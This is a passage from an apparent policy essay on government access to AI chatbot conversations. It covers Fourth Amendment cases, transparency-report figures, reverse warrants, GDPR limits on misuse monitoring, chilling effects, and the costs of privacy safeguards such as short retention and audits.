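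In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling 6–3 that police had carried out a search when they obtained location data from Google. It compared the data to a personal journal. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, point out that the ruling covers location data and does not settle whether chat logs are protected. They rely more on *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that police need a warrant for emails held by a provider. Chat logs resemble emails more than bank records, so courts will probably protect them too.

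Companies publish how often governments ask for data. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and earlier half-yearly reports by both companies.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for other account data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 |
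| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 |

The number of requests for user data that OpenAI received rose about elevenfold in 18 months but is still tiny for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 other requests. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, but only seven of 20 other requests.

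These counts leave out national-security orders, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. After a year's delay, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether it received none or dozens.

### Searching for an unknown user

Most of these requests probably name an account. A *reverse warrant* instead describes some behaviour and orders the company to find out who did it. In 2025, US investigators knew a child-exploitation suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, so the investigators got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify who had sent that prompt.

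The Congressional Research Service says this may be the first federal reverse warrant for a chatbot. Suarez and Mieczkowski call it a targeted demand because the investigators were looking for one person. The prompt was so unusual that probably only one user had entered it. But Pfefferkorn warns that if OpenAI can find one account this way, it can presumably list many, such as the accounts of everyone who asked about a particular protest.

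Such demands can grow quickly, as Google's experience suggests. Warrants for data on everyone near a certain place grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

Better misuse detection could make this problem worse. A tool that finds every account with similar prompts helps investigators uncover a fraud ring, but a court could order the provider to use it for the police. The provider might lose a challenge to an overly broad warrant, but it can't hand over conversations it has already deleted.

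A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. In January 2026, OpenAI also had to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence*. The users received no notice and had no chance to object.

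A privacy policy that tells users their data may be disclosed can also count against them in court. In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant argued that attorney-client privilege protected his conversations with Claude. The judge disagreed, partly because Claude's privacy policy allows disclosure to the government (Dykema, *Can the Government Seize Your AI Prompts?*, 2026). Providers still have to tell users about disclosure, but the ruling makes that warning more important than most users probably realise.

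### When a company's search becomes the government's

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent roughly 160 child-abuse reports for every government request for data it received. The legal rules for what companies find on their own may therefore matter more often than the rules for warrants.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and its agents, so a company can search its own records without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen. Under this *private-search doctrine*, a provider can scan conversations and report what it finds, but the authorities can't search further than the provider did.

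*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) tested that limit. AOL's software scanned an email with four images attached and matched one of them to a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four images. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was part of the government or acting for it, and that NCMEC had searched more than AOL had.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four images that its software had matched, but no Google employee had opened them. An officer opened them without a warrant, and an appeals court ruled the search unlawful. Two other appeals courts had already accepted similar searches, reasoning that a hash match makes an image's contents almost certain.

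That reasoning is harder to apply to an AI classifier, whose flags are often wrong. If a classifier flags a conversation about a bomb and the provider forwards it unread, the police might need a warrant to read it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. If an employee has already read it, the police probably don't need one. Keeping staff out of conversations to protect privacy may therefore make a company's reports less useful, so a company that wants its evidence to be admissible in court has a reason to let more employees read them.

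The doctrine also depends on the company acting for its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Some of the rules allowed railways to run tests but did not require them to, and the Court still applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had encouraged the testing and wanted access to the results.

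If Congress ordered providers to scan every conversation for planned violence, a court might treat each scan as a warrantless government search. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence, which could make some attackers harder to convict. US child-abuse law avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require companies to search. A duty to report only what a company has already found would carry less risk.

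BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports related objections from critics of mandatory reporting in Canada. Sharon Polsky, a privacy advocate, questions how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Geist argues that people wouldn't want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and sees no significant difference with chatbots. But a chatbot may be helping to plan the crime, while an email company only carries the message. That gives a provider a stronger reason to screen its model's answers, though it doesn't settle what the provider should tell the police.

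### The European approach

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data, even if no government is involved. A provider that monitors its traffic will often rely on *legitimate interests*, which requires that the monitoring be necessary for a lawful purpose and that users' rights not outweigh that purpose. The regulation gives fraud prevention as an example and also recognises an interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases.

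The phrase "individual cases" is an important limit. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent or detect crime, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. It may process data for that purpose if a law requires it to. A provider that looks for people defrauding its own service therefore has a stronger claim to a legitimate interest than one that searches for information a government might want.

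Data about health, religion and political opinions has extra protection under the regulation, and legitimate interests alone are not enough to justify processing it. People discuss all three subjects with chatbots, and a classifier can't avoid this data because it has to process a message before it can tell what the message is about. A provider would need to rely on one of the regulation's narrower exceptions, and none fits general misuse screening perfectly.

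The law also distinguishes between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use data, and a *processor*, which handles data for somebody else. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* treats the company as a controller for consumer chats but a processor for data it handles on behalf of commercial customers. A processor is supposed to follow its customer's instructions. But if it investigates that customer for fraud, it is presumably making its own decisions and may have to take on a controller's duties.

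Willing reports that regulated businesses couldn't use Anthropic's strongest models because storing their data violated the GDPR and other privacy rules. That is too broad a claim about the GDPR, which sets no fixed limit for such logs but requires companies to keep data no longer than necessary. Keeping data for 30 days could be hard to justify for a hospital's patient records but easy to justify for a games company's data.

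The GDPR might also apply to the relayed conversations, many of which passed through services that Anthropic said Europeans commonly use. A controller that receives people's data from someone else normally has to tell those people within a month, with exceptions if this would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of the processing. If the GDPR applied, Anthropic might have had to notify some of the people affected or rely on an exception.

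### Does monitoring change what people ask?

EFF, a US digital-rights group, argues that without privacy protections people would be reluctant to use AI to learn, express themselves or seek help. The claim is plausible, but the best-known evidence for it comes from older technologies.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles about terrorism-related subjects. After news of mass surveillance by the US government broke in June 2013, visits fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on how he measured it. Articles on other subjects didn't show a similar drop. Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia is legal, so some of the people who stopped were probably students or worried citizens.

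Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after the same news. In the United States, searches fell for terms that people they surveyed had rated as more likely to get someone into trouble with the government. Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single news story, so other events could explain part of the change.

These findings may not fully apply to chatbots. People in 2013 were reacting to secret government surveillance, while AI companies disclose their monitoring in policies that few people read. But a conversation can reveal much more than a search, so users who think about monitoring have more reason to hold back. The effect could be small in ordinary use but large after a well-publicised police referral.

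Providers could test this themselves. News that OpenAI had reviewed and banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account came out in February 2026. Using only totals, OpenAI could compare how often people discussed violent thoughts, suicide or abuse in the weeks before and after the news. A fall in all three, with no change in an unrelated topic such as cooking, would suggest that the publicity had discouraged people from seeking help.

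There is better evidence that businesses react. Microsoft's restriction on Fable 5 shows that a retention rule can stop even lawful users from using a model. Microsoft was probably worried about confidentiality rather than being reported, but the provider lost legitimate use either way.

### What each safeguard costs

Privacy safeguards differ in how much they interfere with finding misuse.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs detection |
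|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Limits what thieves, courts and staff can get | Investigators lose the early part of slow campaigns |
| Aggregation | Lets staff study groups without reading individual chats | Hides rare threats and small groups of accounts |
| Logged human access | Discourages snooping and leaves evidence of it | Very little, apart from some delay |
| Notice to users | Lets people object or correct a mistake | Little if general; can alert suspects if specific |
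| Outside audit | Checks whether the company follows its own rules | Staff time, and some risk of leaking its methods |
| Transparency reports | Shows the public the scale of monitoring and disclosure | Very little if they contain only totals |

Short retention most clearly hampers investigations. Suppose an operation sends 100 requests a day for 60 days before anyone notices. With 30 days of records, investigators can read half of its 6,000 requests, but with seven days they can read only 700.

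Aggregation is more of a drawback when the danger is concentrated in a few accounts. A rule that hid every group of fewer than 50 accounts would have hidden the Bangladeshi propagandist's 29 accounts. Aggregation therefore suits research on how people use AI better than it suits investigations. It doesn't guarantee privacy either, as the attack on the copy of Clio showed.

Specific notices need careful timing. If a provider told users immediately that somebody had read their chat, a criminal with a hundred accounts could learn which requests attracted attention. The provider could wait a few months and notify only the users it had cleared, but a patient operator might still learn from those notices what passes review. For government requests, Anthropic notifies the affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. OpenAI (2026) similarly promises to notify users before disclosure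 in civil cases, where that is legal and appropriate.

Outside audits are more useful if they test for serious failures. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than the company considers practical. An auditor could also pick 200 random entries from the staff access log and check whether each employee had a good reason to open the conversation. The auditor might need to see some private chats, so the provider would have to choose someone bound by strict confidentiality.

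Providers should first log staff access to conversations, audit the log and publish better transparency reports, because these steps protect users without weakening detection much. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires both companies to report on their moderation of the services it covers. Anthropic also reports its bans, appeals, child-abuse reports and legal requests every six months, but those figures don't include how many conversations its staff opened or what share turned out to involve misuse. Outsiders could use those two numbers to estimate how many innocent people's conversations staff read for each offender the company finds.
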